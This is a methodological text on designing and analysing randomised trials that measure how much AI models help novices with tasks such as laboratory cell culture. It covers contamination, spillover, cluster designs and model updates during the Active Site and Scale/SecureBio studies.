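Choosing covariates after seeing the results raises the false-positive rate. Suppose one covariate has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. An analyst who runs a one-sided 5% test with and without adjusting for it, and reports the better result, will find uplift from a useless model about 7% of the time. The rate rises with more covariates to choose from. In the Active Site trial, the AI arm had slightly lower reasoning scores than the control arm, 114.4 against 115.5. If those scores were representative of all participants, adjusting for them would have added about a point to the estimated uplift in cell culture and lowered the one-sided P value of a z-test from about 0.04 to about 0.02. The team should therefore name the covariates and the adjustment method in its registration. Lin thinks the strongest reasons to prefer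 unadjusted estimates are transparency and the risk of this kind of search, and he agrees with Freedman that researchers should present unadjusted estimates first.

Too many strata can bring back the imbalance that stratification is meant to prevent. Five yes-or-no variables create 32 strata, or about five people in each for a trial the size of Active Site's. Some strata will contain only one person, leaving no one in the same stratum to compare them with. If the team assigns people in blocks of four, most strata will end with an incomplete block, and the arms will typically differ in size by about five people. It is better to stratify on the one or two strongest predictors and adjust for the rest with regression.

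Ignoring the strata in the analysis wastes much of their benefit. In the example with 80 novices, stratification lowers the true standard error to 10.0 points, but the ordinary formula still gives 11.0. A one-sided 5% test then produces false positives only 3.6% of the time, and its power falls from 90% to 87%. Active Site's main test ignored the session strata, which probably reduced its power only slightly unless morning and afternoon participants differed greatly in ability.

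## When participants influence each other or controls use AI

Baseline measurements make a comparison more precise, but they can't correct it if controls have used AI or learned from people who have it. The formulas so far assume that neither happens. Interference means that one person's outcome depends on another participant's assignment or behaviour. Spillover is interference in which the benefit of AI access passes from one participant to another. Contamination means that controls use AI against the rules.

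The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected participants to influence each other and controls to use AI. One thought cheating would be much more common than in drug trials, because control patients usually can't get the drug, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. The interviewees expected spillover mainly where participants see each other often, as in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces. Both risks are greater in longer and more realistic trials. Paskov and colleagues conclude that interference has precedents in other fields, but that the standard remedies are inadequate for trials of language models.

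The direction of the bias depends on what participants do:

| What happens | Measured uplift, if the model helps |
|---|---|
| Controls use AI | Too small |
| AI participants pass on what they learned to controls | Too small |
| Members of the same arm help each other | Too large or too small, and less certain than it looks |
| The two arms compete for equipment or prizes | Usually too large |

Participants who help others in their own arm can raise or lower the measured uplift. If one person in the AI arm gets a good answer from a model and shows it to everyone in the room, the arm does better than its members would have done alone. Controls who pool what they find on the internet may partly make up for having no model.

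Competition between the arms inflates the measured uplift by making the controls do worse. Suppose ten people in each arm share equipment that allows only eight of the twenty to finish. Without the model, four people in each arm would finish. With it, six people in the AI arm are ready early and take six of the eight places, leaving two for the controls. The measured success rates are 60% and 20%, an uplift of 40 points. With enough equipment for everyone, they would have been 60% and 40%, an uplift of 20 points. A prize for the fastest participants can also inflate uplift if controls give up once they fall behind. Active Site's bonus went to anyone who completed the protocol, so participants did not have to compete for it.

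### How much dilution costs

Suppose the model raises a person's chance of success from p to p + Δ. A share c of the controls uses AI and gains the full benefit, and a share u of the AI arm never uses it. Then

control arm's success rate = p + cΔ

AI arm's success rate = p + (1 − u)Δ

measured effect = (1 − c − u)Δ

The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − c − u)².

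| c + u | Measured uplift when the true uplift is 20 points | Required sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 points | 1.11 times as large |
| 10% | 18 points | 1.23 times |
| 20% | 16 points | 1.56 times |
| 30% | 14 points | 2.04 times |
| 50% | 10 points | 4 times |

The factor is approximate because contamination also changes the control arm's success rate, and therefore the amount of chance variation. Without contamination, detecting a doubling of a 6.6% success rate takes 349 people per arm. If one control in five uses AI, the factor raises this to about 546, while the full formula gives 579.

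Spillover reduces the measured effect in the same way, except that a control who hears about the model's advice usually gains only part of the benefit. If a quarter of the controls gain half the benefit, the measured effect shrinks by 12.5% and the required sample grows by a factor of 1.31.

Recruiting more people restores power but doesn't correct the underestimate of the effect. With 20% dilution, a large trial would reliably detect a true uplift of 20 points but would measure it as 16. The underestimate is most dangerous when the aim is to rule uplift out. A true uplift of 15 points would be measured as only 12, so to exclude 15 points the team has to show that the measured effect is below 12. If the base rate is 6.6% and the model has no effect, this raises the number of people needed per arm from 47 to 74.

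### AI use among Active Site's controls

Active Site took several steps to keep its controls from using AI. Hong and colleagues gave participants Chromebooks and phones to use during sessions, and blocked chatbots on both the devices and the network. They also blocked the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, and could not use email or messaging apps.

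These measures could not control what participants did at home. Sessions took up 20 hours a week, and for the other 148 the team had to rely on a rule against using AI for the tasks or studying for them. The team therefore asked controls, when they finished or left the study, whether they had ever used an AI tool during it. Of the 76 controls, 65 said never, two said once, two said occasionally (in no more than a quarter of sessions) and seven gave no answer.

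If the four participants who admitted using AI had gained its full benefit, c would be 5.3% and the required sample would be 1.11 times as large. That assumption is pessimistic because they used AI so little. If the benefit were proportional to the number of sessions, the required sample would be about 1.01 times as large. Hong and colleagues repeated the analysis without these four people and reached the same conclusions.

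Some controls may have used AI without admitting it in the survey. If all seven who gave no answer had also used AI and gained its full benefit, the total would be 11 of the 76 controls and the factor would be 1.37. But those seven had withdrawn or lost contact with the team, and nobody who left early or missed too many sessions completed the three core tasks. Any AI use among them therefore probably didn't affect the main result.

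In the AI arm, two of the 77 participants withdrew within 48 hours without opening the tools. Adding them to the 11 controls gives a total dilution of 17%. Correcting for this would change the estimated effect on end-to-end success from −1.4 points to −1.7, and the upper confidence limit from 6.9 points to 8.3. The trial would still have ruled out an uplift of 15 points. Contamination on this scale can't explain why the trial found no uplift in end-to-end success.

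### The effect on people who follow their assignment

Intention-to-treat analysis estimates the effect of *offering* a model. A team may also want to know the effect of *using* it, since someone who intends to misuse a model will presumably open it. One approach, proposed by some of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed, is to exclude participants who broke the rules. These experts also suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants could admit violations without penalty so that researchers could exclude their data.

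Excluding rule-breakers biases the comparison, because they differ from other people and each arm loses a different kind of person. Suppose a trial has these three kinds of participant, in equal proportions in both arms:

| Kind of participant | Share | Success if assigned to the AI arm | Success if assigned to the control arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the assignment | 75% | 30% | 20% |
| Uses AI in either arm | 10% | 50% | 50% |
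| Uses no AI in either arm | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone | 100% | 29% | 21.5% |

The intention-to-treat effect is 7.5 points. Excluding rule-breakers removes unsuccessful non-users from the AI arm, leaving a success rate of 32.4%, and successful participants who used AI from the control arm, leaving 18.3%. The difference is 14 points, although the model adds only 10 points for people who follow their assignment.

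Those people are called compliers, and researchers can recover the effect on them without knowing who they are. People who would do the same thing in either arm contribute nothing to the difference between the arms, so the whole difference comes from the compliers:

complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / (share of the AI arm using AI − share of the control arm using AI)

Here 85% of the AI arm and 10% of the control arm use AI, so the complier effect is 7.5 / 0.75, or 10 points, and calculating it doesn't require excluding anyone's data. An amnesty helps by giving a better estimate of the share of controls who use AI.

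The calculation assumes that assignment is random and changes how many people use AI. It also assumes that nobody would use AI only when assigned to go without it, and that assignment affects results only through a person's own use of AI. The last assumption fails if controls become discouraged on learning that they won't get a model, or if spillover lets them benefit from AI without using it.

"Use" is also hard to define. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. Under that definition, someone in the AI arm who uses the tool for half of their tasks would count as a non-user but still benefit, and the formula would attribute that benefit to the compliers and overestimate the effect on them. Counting any use at all avoids this problem, but the result is then an average over heavy and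 very light users.

Estimating the complier effect doesn't recover lost power. If the uptake in each arm is known, the formula divides both the estimate and its standard error by 0.75, so the P value stays the same. For cell culture in the Active Site trial, adjusting for the four controls who used AI and the two people who never opened the tools changes the estimate from 13.6 points to 14.7. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends intention-to-treat as the primary analysis and the complier effect as a sensitivity check, which seems right for trials with so little rule-breaking. If a third of the controls used AI, the complier effect and its assumptions would both matter much more.

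### Keeping the arms apart

Preventing contamination is better than correcting for it. Besides restricted devices, the experts suggested monitoring the control group, recruiting from dispersed places, scheduling the arms at different times and designing incentives that reward compliance. Incentives are hard to get right because a large reward for success makes participants try as hard as someone with a real motive would, but also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

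Active Site put its trial arms in separate spaces, which limits spillover during sessions. Participants could still meet elsewhere, since most were undergraduates from the same city. But if everyone with a model works in one room and everyone without one works in another, any difference between the rooms looks like an effect of the model. One room may have a more reliable incubator, a coordinator who explains the rules more clearly, or a few talkative people who teach everyone else.

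If both arms work in the same room, the incubator helps them equally, but controls can see the screens of participants who have a model. The team has to decide which risk is greater. Mixing the arms is usually safe in a one-hour test at individual desks, because participants have little chance to talk, but separating them is easier to defend for eight weeks of laboratory work.

### People who share a room

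People who work together tend to have similar outcomes, even if researchers randomised them individually, so the design effect for several tasks by one person also applies to people in the same group. If each group has m people, all in the same arm, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is now the intraclass correlation within groups.

Active Site's 153 participants worked in at least four groups, because the two arms used separate spaces and there were two sessions a day. If there were exactly four groups, each had about 38 people. An intraclass correlation of 0.01 would then give a design effect of 1.37, making the 153 participants statistically equivalent to about 112 independent ones. A correlation of 0.05 would raise the design effect to 2.85 and reduce the equivalent number to about 54.

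These small correlations correspond to noticeable differences between groups. In cell culture, where 62% of all participants succeeded, an intraclass correlation of 0.01 means that the true success rates of different groups have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and a correlation of 0.05 means about 11. The standard error of the cell-culture comparison would rise from 7.8 points to 9.1 or 13.2 respectively, and the one-sided P value of the z-test would rise from 0.04 to about 0.07 or 0.15. Even these figures are too optimistic, because two groups per arm are far too few to estimate how much groups vary.

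The number of rooms matters as well as the number of groups. If each arm used the same room in the morning and the afternoon, the trial had only two rooms, and no statistical correction can separate the effect of the room from the effect of the model. Hong and colleagues don't report how many rooms there were. Their Fisher's test is still a valid test of whether being assigned to an arm, including its room and the other people in it, made any difference. Attributing a difference to the model also requires assuming that the rooms were equally good places to work.

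That assumption is plausible for Active Site, because participants worked on their own and the assessors were blinded, so they couldn't favour one room. It is still an assumption, though, and a future trial could rely on it less. The arms could swap rooms halfway through so that each had equal use of the better incubator, although participants' cells would have to move too and participants would still share a room with the same people. The team could also use more, smaller rooms. With eight groups of about 19 instead of four of 38, an intraclass correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of 1.9 instead of 2.85.

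Adding people to existing rooms helps much less than adding rooms. However many people share a room, they provide no more statistical information than 1/ρ independent participants, where ρ is the intraclass correlation. At ρ = 0.05, that limit is 20 participants.

### Randomising whole groups

When people in a group are bound to share what they learn, the team can assign the whole group to one arm, which is called cluster randomisation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way interference spreads, so a trial in schools might randomise classes. This prevents spillover between arms as long as people in different classes don't mix, but each person adds less statistical power than they would if randomised individually.

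Suppose a team wants to detect a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40% among students in laboratory classes of 20. Randomising individuals would take 89 people per arm. At an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so randomising classes takes 174 people per arm, or nine classes. Because the variation between classes must be estimated from only 18 of them, the analysis requires a t-test with 16 degrees of freedom. This raises the requirement to ten classes, or 200 people, per arm, which is more than twice as many as individual randomisation would need.

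| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Classes per arm | People per arm | Dilution that would cost as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 7 | 140 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 10 | 200 | 33% |
| 0.10 | 2.90 | 14 | 280 | 44% |

The last column shows how much the effect could be diluted in an individually randomised trial before that trial needed as many people as a cluster randomised one. At an intraclass correlation of 0.05, randomising individuals needs fewer people unless spillover and contamination remove about a third of the effect. A team that only wants to know whether a model helps should therefore often accept some spillover. If the size of the effect matters, as it does when ruling uplift out, cluster randomisation is worth using at lower levels of dilution, because extra participants don't remove the bias from spillover.

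Cluster randomisation doesn't stop contamination. A student in a control class can still use a chatbot at home, and a whole class may start doing so once one student does.

A trial that randomises very few groups can't produce convincing evidence, however large the groups are. If whole classes are randomised, with two in each arm, there are six ways to choose which two get the model. If the model does nothing, the two best classes will end up in the AI arm one time in six, so a test based on the random assignment can't give a one-sided P value below about 17%. With three classes per arm, there are 20 possible assignments and the P value can be as low as 5%, but only if every AI class beats every control class. With four per arm, there are 70 and the minimum is about 1.4%.

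The team should also enrol everyone before it randomises the classes. If students know which classes will have the model when they enrol, the keenest AI users may choose those classes, and randomising the classes no longer makes the students in them comparable.

### Varying the share of people with AI

Cluster randomisation prevents spillover between arms but can't measure it. Hudgens and Halloran (2008) showed how to do so with two rounds of randomisation. Researchers first randomly assign each group a share of members to treat, perhaps a quarter in some groups and three quarters in others. They then randomly choose which members of each group get the treatment. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) lists the effects that Hudgens and Halloran define. An invented example with laboratory classes illustrates them:

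| Share of the class with AI | Success among people with AI | Success among people without | Whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% | 20% |
| 25% | 40% | 24% | 28% |
| 75% | 44% | 34% | 41.5% |

The direct effect is what a person gains from her own access while everyone else's stays the same. It is 16 points in classes where 25% have AI and 10 points where 75% do. The indirect effect is what she gains from other people's access while her own stays the same. For someone without AI, moving from a class with 25% access to one with 75% adds 10 points. The total effect is what she gains from making that move and getting AI herself, which takes her from 24% to 44%, or 20 points. The overall effect compares a whole class with one where nobody has AI, and for 75% access it is 21.5 points.

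An ordinary trial in classes where three quarters of the students had AI would report an uplift of 10 points. That is correct as a comparison between classmates, but it misses more than half of the model's benefit to the class. Vaccines produce the same pattern, since they also protect people who don't get them. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) recounts a hypothetical cholera trial by Hudgens and Halloran in which the direct effect was 3.64 at 30% coverage and 1.30 at 50%. The direct effect was smaller at 50% because the unvaccinated were at lower risk, not because the vaccine had become weaker. Adding the unvaccinated group's gain of 2.81 brought the total effect to 4.11.

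The design assumes that nobody influences people in other groups. It usually also assumes that only the share of treated people in a group matters, not which people are treated. This second assumption is doubtful for AI access, because one enthusiastic user who explains everything to her classmates may matter more than five quiet ones. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) notes that researchers can estimate the direct and indirect effects without it, but can't obtain a valid standard error without some extra assumption. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) extends the approach to networks, where influence can extend beyond a group, but researchers then have to know in advance how one person's assignment can affect another person.

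Sample size is a bigger obstacle. Estimating the indirect effect requires comparing people without AI in different classes, and a class of 20 with 75% access has only five of them. At an intraclass correlation of 0.05, detecting the 10-point indirect effect in the example takes about 64 classes at each level of access, or 2,560 people in total. Few uplift trials have had even 1,000 participants. Two-stage designs could suit a company introducing an AI tool across hundreds of offices, but they are unlikely to suit a laboratory trial.

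### When sharing is part of the effect

Whether a team should prevent sharing depends on whose performance it wants to measure. If the concern is a novice acting alone, participants should work alone in both arms, as they did at Active Site. A company deciding whether to buy a model for a whole department has good reason to allow sharing, because employees will also share prompts and answers after the purchase. A trial that prevented this would probably understate the benefit to the company. The company should randomise departments and let people within each one talk.

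A biosecurity trial might also study small teams, if its threat model involves several people working together. The team is then the unit of randomisation and of analysis. Each team gives only one result, but teams succeed more often than individuals. Suppose four novices work in parallel and the team succeeds if any of them does. An individual success rate of 6.6% becomes a team rate of 23.9%, and doubling the individual rate raises the team rate to 43.2%. Detecting that rise takes 101 teams (404 people) per arm, compared with 349 people per arm when participants work alone.

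Real teams would divide the work and correct each other's mistakes, so the rates could be quite different. A pilot would have to use teams to estimate them, because results from individuals are a poor substitute. A model might add little to a team that already has a careful reader and a good experimenter, or it might supply the one skill that all four members lack.

The same reasoning applies to AI use by controls. If the question is what a new model adds to the chatbots people already have, controls should be free to use those chatbots, and doing so isn't contamination. The registration should state which tools each arm may use and whether participants may help one another, because behaviour that violates the protocol in one trial can be part of the effect being measured in another.

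## When the model changes during the trial

Even if everyone keeps to their assigned tools, the model may be changed or replaced during a trial that lasts for months. The notation Y(1) would then no longer refer to a single treatment. Paskov and colleagues rated nine challenges in uplift trials by how specific they are to language models. Only changes to the model during a trial got the highest rating, because there is little precedent for them in other fields.

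### Four kinds of change

An announced release is the easiest change to handle, because the team knows its date and can decide who gets the new model. The publicity may also affect participants, for example by making the AI arm more hopeful and discouraging controls.

A silent change is harder to spot. The provider alters the model but keeps its name, so participants who ask the same question in July and August get different answers.

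Even when the model itself stays the same, providers can also change the help that participants get by altering the safety filters, the hidden instructions that accompany each question, or tools such as web search and code execution. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had planned an experiment around models that could run code and install software. The same model later refused far more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier snapshot.

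That expert also encountered the fourth kind of change, in which the provider withdraws a version. If this happens halfway through a trial, the model's users have to switch to another one, and some of what they learned about prompting the old one may no longer apply.

The control arm's tools can change too. If a search engine starts placing AI answers above its results, control participants get some of the treatment without breaking any rule.

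### What the comparison measures after a change

Suppose everyone in the AI arm gets a new model on the same morning. The two arms are still random samples of the same people, working over the same weeks, so the difference between them is still a fair estimate of an effect. But the estimand is now the effect of access to one model until that morning and to a better one afterwards, rather than to one model for the whole period.

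Uneven exposure to an update makes it unclear what the treatment is. Suppose the old model adds 5 percentage points to anyone's chance of success and the new one adds 15, but the provider updates only the heavier users, who make up half of the AI arm. Without AI, 30% of the heavier users and 10% of the lighter ones would succeed. With AI, 45% and 15% do. The success rate is 30% in the AI arm and 20% in the control arm, so the measured uplift is 10 points, which is not the effect of either model. An analyst who compared updated accounts with the others would find a gap of 30 points, although the update adds only 10 points over the old model.

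### Averaging over sessions

How much weight does each model get when the change reaches everyone at once? Suppose a trial has 39 sessions. A model that would add 5 points if people had it throughout is available for the first 27, and one that would add 15 points is available for the last 12. If effects add up session by session, the trial estimates

(27 × 5 + 12 × 15) / 39 = 8.1 points

This is reasonable when each session produces its own result, such as a set of questions answered that day. It also works fairly well if everyone who hasn't finished a task has the same small chance of finishing it in each session. For example, if that chance is 1% without AI, 1.2% with the old model and 1.65% with the new one, the uplift is about 8.4 points.

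Completing a long task rarely works like that, because each step depends on earlier ones. Suppose the new model is better only at choosing materials, and the work that follows takes 15 sessions. Someone who corrects a wrong choice in session 28 can't finish in time, so the uplift stays at 5 points. If the new model is instead better only at the last step, which nobody reaches before session 28, everyone has the new model by the time they reach that step, and the uplift is the full 15 points. The same two models, released on the same dates, can therefore produce any uplift from 5 to 15 points.

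### Detecting a change in uplift

If half the participants take part before the model changes and half after, detecting a difference in uplift between the old and new models takes four times as many people as detecting an overall uplift of the same size. Each half gives an uplift estimate with twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the two variances add when one estimate is subtracted from the other. The same factor of four applies to any interaction between two equal groups.

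The change in uplift is usually smaller than the uplift itself, which further raises the number of people needed to detect it. If the base rate is 20% and the uplift rises from 10 points to 20 at the midpoint, a trial needs about 300 people to detect the average uplift of 15 points and about 2,600 to detect the 10-point change.

An uneven split makes the factor even larger. If a fraction f of the participants take part before the change, the factor is 1/(f(1 − f)). This is 4.7 when the change comes after 27 of 39 equal batches, and 11 when only a tenth of the participants take part after the change.

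Comparing early and late members of the AI arm without using the controls gives an estimate with half the variance of the proper test. But it counts the effects of anything else that changed, such as clearer instructions or more able recruits, as effects of the new model.

### GPT-5 in the Active Site trial

In the Active Site trial, the AI arm received GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18. Hong and colleagues call these days 28 and 35. These must be session numbers, because August 7 was six weeks after the start. Participants in the AI arm therefore had GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Opus 4.1 for the last five.

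Neither release broke the protocol, because the team had defined the treatment as three families of models and promised access to the current ones. The trial therefore estimates the effect of access to whatever those three companies offered that summer. Participants had GPT-5 for less than a third of the time, so the trial is not a test of that model.

The mix of models also differed from task to task. Half of the AI arm had passed cell culture by about calendar day 31, roughly a week before GPT-5 arrived. These participants made up nearly three quarters of everyone in the arm who ever passed, so the cell-culture result mostly reflects the models available in June. RNA quantification did not open until session 23, and participants had GPT-5 for 12 of the 17 sessions that remained.

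The trial could not have detected extra help from GPT-5 on end-to-end success, because only nine people succeeded in total. For cell culture, suppose 38 people in each arm had yet to pass when GPT-5 arrived, and a quarter of those in the control arm went on to do so. The trial would have had 90% power to detect uplift among these remaining participants only if it was at least about 32 percentage points, and a *change* in uplift would have had to be larger still. The remaining participants in the two arms were also no longer comparable. If the earlier models had already helped more people pass, those left in the AI arm would have been weaker on average than those left in the control arm.

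Participants' opinions also don't establish whether the newer models helped more. Hong and colleagues found that the AI arm's belief that the models were helping fell between week 2 and week 8, even though better models had become available in between. But by week 8, participants had spent weeks on molecular cloning, where the models often gave them wrong sequences, so the decline may reflect the tasks more than the new models.

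### Claude Opus 4 in the Scale and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues made Claude Opus 4 available when it came out, halfway through their data collection. They report that only 11% of participants used it and that they found no significant effect on the results.

If the 11% refers to all 57 participants, about six people used Opus 4. Comparing six people with the other 51 has 90% power only if the two groups differ by at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is three to four times the default planning effect of 0.3 to 0.4. The six also chose the model themselves, so even a significant difference could be due to how people who try new models differ from those who don't. Finding no significant impact is therefore almost no evidence about how helpful Opus 4 was.

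The low uptake is better evidence that the release hardly affected the main finding. If Opus 4 users gave 11% of the AI-assisted answers and the model raised their accuracy by 20 points, average accuracy with AI would rise by only 2.2 points, compared with the increase of about 12 that the study found. However, Opus 4 users' share of the answers could be higher than their share of the participants. If two of the six were among the ten participants who answered most of the questions, they could have produced a fifth of those answers.

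The design also gave some protection. Participants worked on whichever benchmark had the fewest completed tasks, which spread the change across all six written-question benchmarks. The ten people who alternated between conditions worked without AI before and after the release, so a general improvement over the two months would have raised their scores both with and without AI.

### Choosing how to handle new models

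A team has four main options:

| Option | What the result describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pin one version | Help from that version | May be out of date when the results appear |
| Offer the best models available | Help from the leading models during those weeks | Can't say which model helped |
| Enrol cohorts and pin a version in each | Help from each version, and an average | Each cohort is small |
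| Add an arm at each release | Help from each model, compared with controls from the same period | Needs continuous recruitment and many people |

A pinned version is a model snapshot and configuration that stay the same for the whole trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists pinning among the design choices that protect a causal comparison. The configuration has to include the filters, hidden instructions and tools, because if the extra refusals came from a filter, fixing the model alone would not have prevented them. Outside researchers also need the provider's cooperation. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted providers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study, label every version and configuration, and give researchers access to snapshots in secure environments.

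A pinned model can be obsolete by the time the results are published. The report on the Active Site trial came out six months after the trial's last session.

Offering the best models available avoids some of this delay and better reflects what a real user would do. This design suits a government that wants to know how much help novices can currently get. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model should keep that model fixed throughout the trial, because a result from a changing mix of models doesn't show whether the developer's own safeguards are adequate.

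For trials that last more than a few months, the best compromise is usually to keep the model version fixed within each cohort and update it between cohorts. Each cohort has its own controls, so the team can calculate a separate uplift for each version. But a single cohort can reliably detect only a large uplift. With 70 people per arm and a base rate of 6.6%, the rate would have to rise to about 24%.

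### Adding an arm at each release

A platform trial has one continuing control arm and adds or drops treatments as it runs. The British RECOVERY trial tested many Covid-19 treatments this way. In an uplift trial, the team would start with model A and a control arm. When model B came out, the team would randomise each new participant to A, B or control.

The controls for B have to be people who enrolled while B was available. Suppose a comparison needs 89 people per arm, and B arrives when A's arm is half full. The 44 controls already enrolled joined too early to count for B, so the trial needs 133 controls, or 311 people in total. It would need 267 if both models had been available from the start, and two separate trials would need 356.

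The team could also randomise people who are already taking part. On August 7, Active Site could have given GPT-5 to a random half of its AI arm and kept the other half on the older models. That would have been a fair test of the new model over the last 12 sessions, but with about 38 people in each half, it could have detected only a very large effect, such as a rise from 10% to 38%. It would also have denied half the arm access to the best models available, which was the treatment the team had set out to study.

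Companies can run larger tests at little extra cost. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that firms often introduce a tool in phases anyway, because they can't give it to everyone at once. If a firm randomises the order in which its offices get the tool, the offices still waiting serve as controls from the same period.

### The trouble with earlier controls

A new arm can be compared with every control since the trial began, or only with the controls who took part at the same time. Suppose 100 controls took part in the first half of a trial, and another 100 took part in the second half alongside 100 people using model B. Using all 200 controls instead of only the second 100 reduces the variance of the comparison by 25%.

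But success rates may drift over time, which is also a problem for response-adaptive allocation. If B has no effect and the success rate rises from 20% in the first half to 30% in the second, the average for all 200 controls is 25%, so B appears to add 5 points. A one-sided 5% test would then give a false positive about 24% of the time. Using only concurrent controls, who are randomised and observed in the same period as the AI participants they are compared with, avoids this problem.

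Statisticians can try to keep the earlier controls by modelling the time trend. The usual model gives each period its own level and assumes that the difference between any two arms stays the same over time. If the first half had only controls, they add no information about B's effect, because they only help estimate the level of a period in which nobody used B.

If 100 people also used model A in each half, they provide a link between the two periods. The change in A's success rate estimates how much the control rate should have changed, so the first-half controls can help to estimate the second-half rate:

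control rate in the second half ≈ control rate in the first half + (A's rate in the second half − A's rate in the first half)

This estimate is noisier than the direct one, so the best combination gives it a weight of one quarter. The variance of the comparison between B and the controls falls by 12.5%, half the reduction from simply pooling the controls, but a trend that affects all arms equally no longer causes bias.

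The statistical model can't correct for a trend that affects the arms differently, and uplift trials are likely to have one. New recruits may be better at using AI than earlier ones were, or the provider may improve model A without announcing it. Suppose 20% of controls succeed throughout, while A's uplift grows from 10 points to 20. The link through A then predicts that 30% of second-half controls should succeed, but the true figure is still 20%. If that prediction gets a weight of one quarter, B looks 2.5 points less helpful than it is. Fitting a straight line through time instead of a separate level for each period also assumes that success changes steadily, which is wrong if it jumps when a new coordinator arrives.

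The main analysis should therefore use only concurrent controls. A saving of 12.5% doesn't justify an assumption that the trial can barely test, though the modelled estimate is a useful secondary result.

### A trial that never stops

The "continuous" trial that Luca Righetti suggests in his post for METR would keep recruiting participants as new models come out. A precise estimate would need data from a long period, so it could not also be recent. Suppose a trial recruits 20 people a week, half for each arm, for a task with a base rate of 20%. The smallest uplift it can detect is 31 percentage points with four weeks of data, 16 points with 13 weeks, and 8 points with a full year. An average over a long period is also slow to reflect changes in uplift. If a new model raises the uplift from 5 points to 25, a 13-week average will have reached only about 11 points a month later.

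Testing each month's recruits separately also raises the risk of false alarms. At the 5% level, the team has a 46% chance of declaring uplift at least once in a year even if no model helps. It needs either a stricter threshold for each test or a rule to test a larger sample after an alarm before deciding on safeguards.

Laboratory work is poorly suited to this design. If 20 people joined each week and each worked for eight weeks, about 160 would be in the laboratory at any time, slightly more than in the whole Active Site trial. At $5,000 for each extra participant, recruiting 20 a week would cost $5.2 million a year. Someone who enrolled on the day a model was released would finish eight weeks later, when newer models might already be out.

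Short computer-based tasks are much more practical. Zhang and colleagues paid participants $50 an hour for coding tasks that took at most five hours. At that rate, testing 20 people a week for five hours each would cost about $260,000 a year in wages. Such a trial would miss the practical difficulties of laboratory work, but it could show when uplift seems to be rising and help a team decide when to run the next laboratory trial.

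A continuous trial also needs a fixed reference point. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes to the baseline hide a large change in what people can do. Suppose controls may always use last year's models, and each year's new models raise the success rate by 5 points. After four years the trial still shows an uplift of 5 points, although the success rate with the latest models is 20 points higher than with the original tools. Keeping a small control arm on the original tools would reveal the full 20-point gain.

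### Monitoring the model

Two reporting standards for medical trials of AI already cover updates. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* explains that SPIRIT-AI requires trial protocols to state how the team will handle them, and that CONSORT-AI covers versions and update policies in the final report. But it notes that both standards assume an otherwise static treatment. An uplift trial needs closer monitoring, which could work as follows:

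1. Before the trial, write down what will happen after each kind of change. For example, a new release might go to the whole AI arm at the next session or wait for the next cohort. A named successor should replace any version that the provider withdraws. If refusals rise above a stated level, the team might pause enrolment.
2. Record the date, participant code, exact model identifier, filter settings and available tools for every request. Test the export of these records in the pilot.
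3. Collect a few hundred fixed test prompts on harmless questions, and run them several times before the trial to establish a baseline. Include vague and badly worded prompts, because a change may affect novices' questions more than experts'.
4. Run the same prompts every week through an account set up like a participant's. Compare the accuracy, refusal rate, length and tool use of the answers with the baseline.
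5. If the results cross a threshold set in advance, repeat the run. If the change persists, ask the provider about it and apply the written rule. Whoever applies the rule shouldn't know which arm is ahead, or they could time an update to favour one result.
6. In the final report, list every version with its dates and its share of use, and give the estimated uplift before and after each change along with its confidence interval.

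Records of how participants use the models can easily end up incomplete. The platform that Zhang and colleagues used automatically logged every query except those to Gemini's Deep Research, so participants had to submit their Deep Research reports themselves. Hong and colleagues could count uploaded images only for the OpenAI and Google models, because Claude's data could not be exported with its files.

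The significance threshold for the test prompts should be strict. With eight weekly runs and a 5% threshold, there would be at least one false alarm about a third of the time even if the model never changed. A 0.5% threshold lowers this to 4%. At that threshold, a run of 200 prompts detects a rise in refusals from 5% to 15% about four times in five, but a fall in accuracy from 70% to 65% only about one time in fifteen. These figures assume that the answers are independent. Repeating the same prompts each week should detect changes somewhat better, because their difficulty stays the same.

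Test prompts are good at catching new filters and missing tools, but they can miss a small change in the quality of advice. If the provider can't guarantee a fixed version of the model, the team should describe the treatment as access to a named service between two dates.

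## Judging what a finished trial could have detected

Once a trial is over, most people look first at whether its result was significant. It is more useful to ask which effects the result excludes. The Active Site trial shows how to find out from a published report:

1. Find the effect that the team planned to detect. Hong and colleagues planned for a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, which is a gain of 21.6 points or a ratio of 2.15.
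2. Find the base rate that the trial achieved, and recalculate the power with it. At 6.6%, the trial had over 97% power to detect a gain of 21.6 points, but only about 46% to detect a ratio of 2.15.
3. Count the units that the researchers assigned independently. Here that is 153 people, or effectively fewer if people who shared a room had similar results. Extra answers or attempts from the same person don't count as extra units.
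4. Find the confidence interval for the primary outcome. It runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points here, or from 0.24 to 2.62 as a ratio. If a report gives only success counts and a P value, the counts are enough to calculate the interval.
5. Decide what uplift would matter, without using the observed effect, and see where it falls. The data exclude an uplift of 10 points but not one of 5.

A developer worried about a 20-point gain therefore got a good test from this trial, while one worried about a doubling did not.

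### Power calculated after the trial

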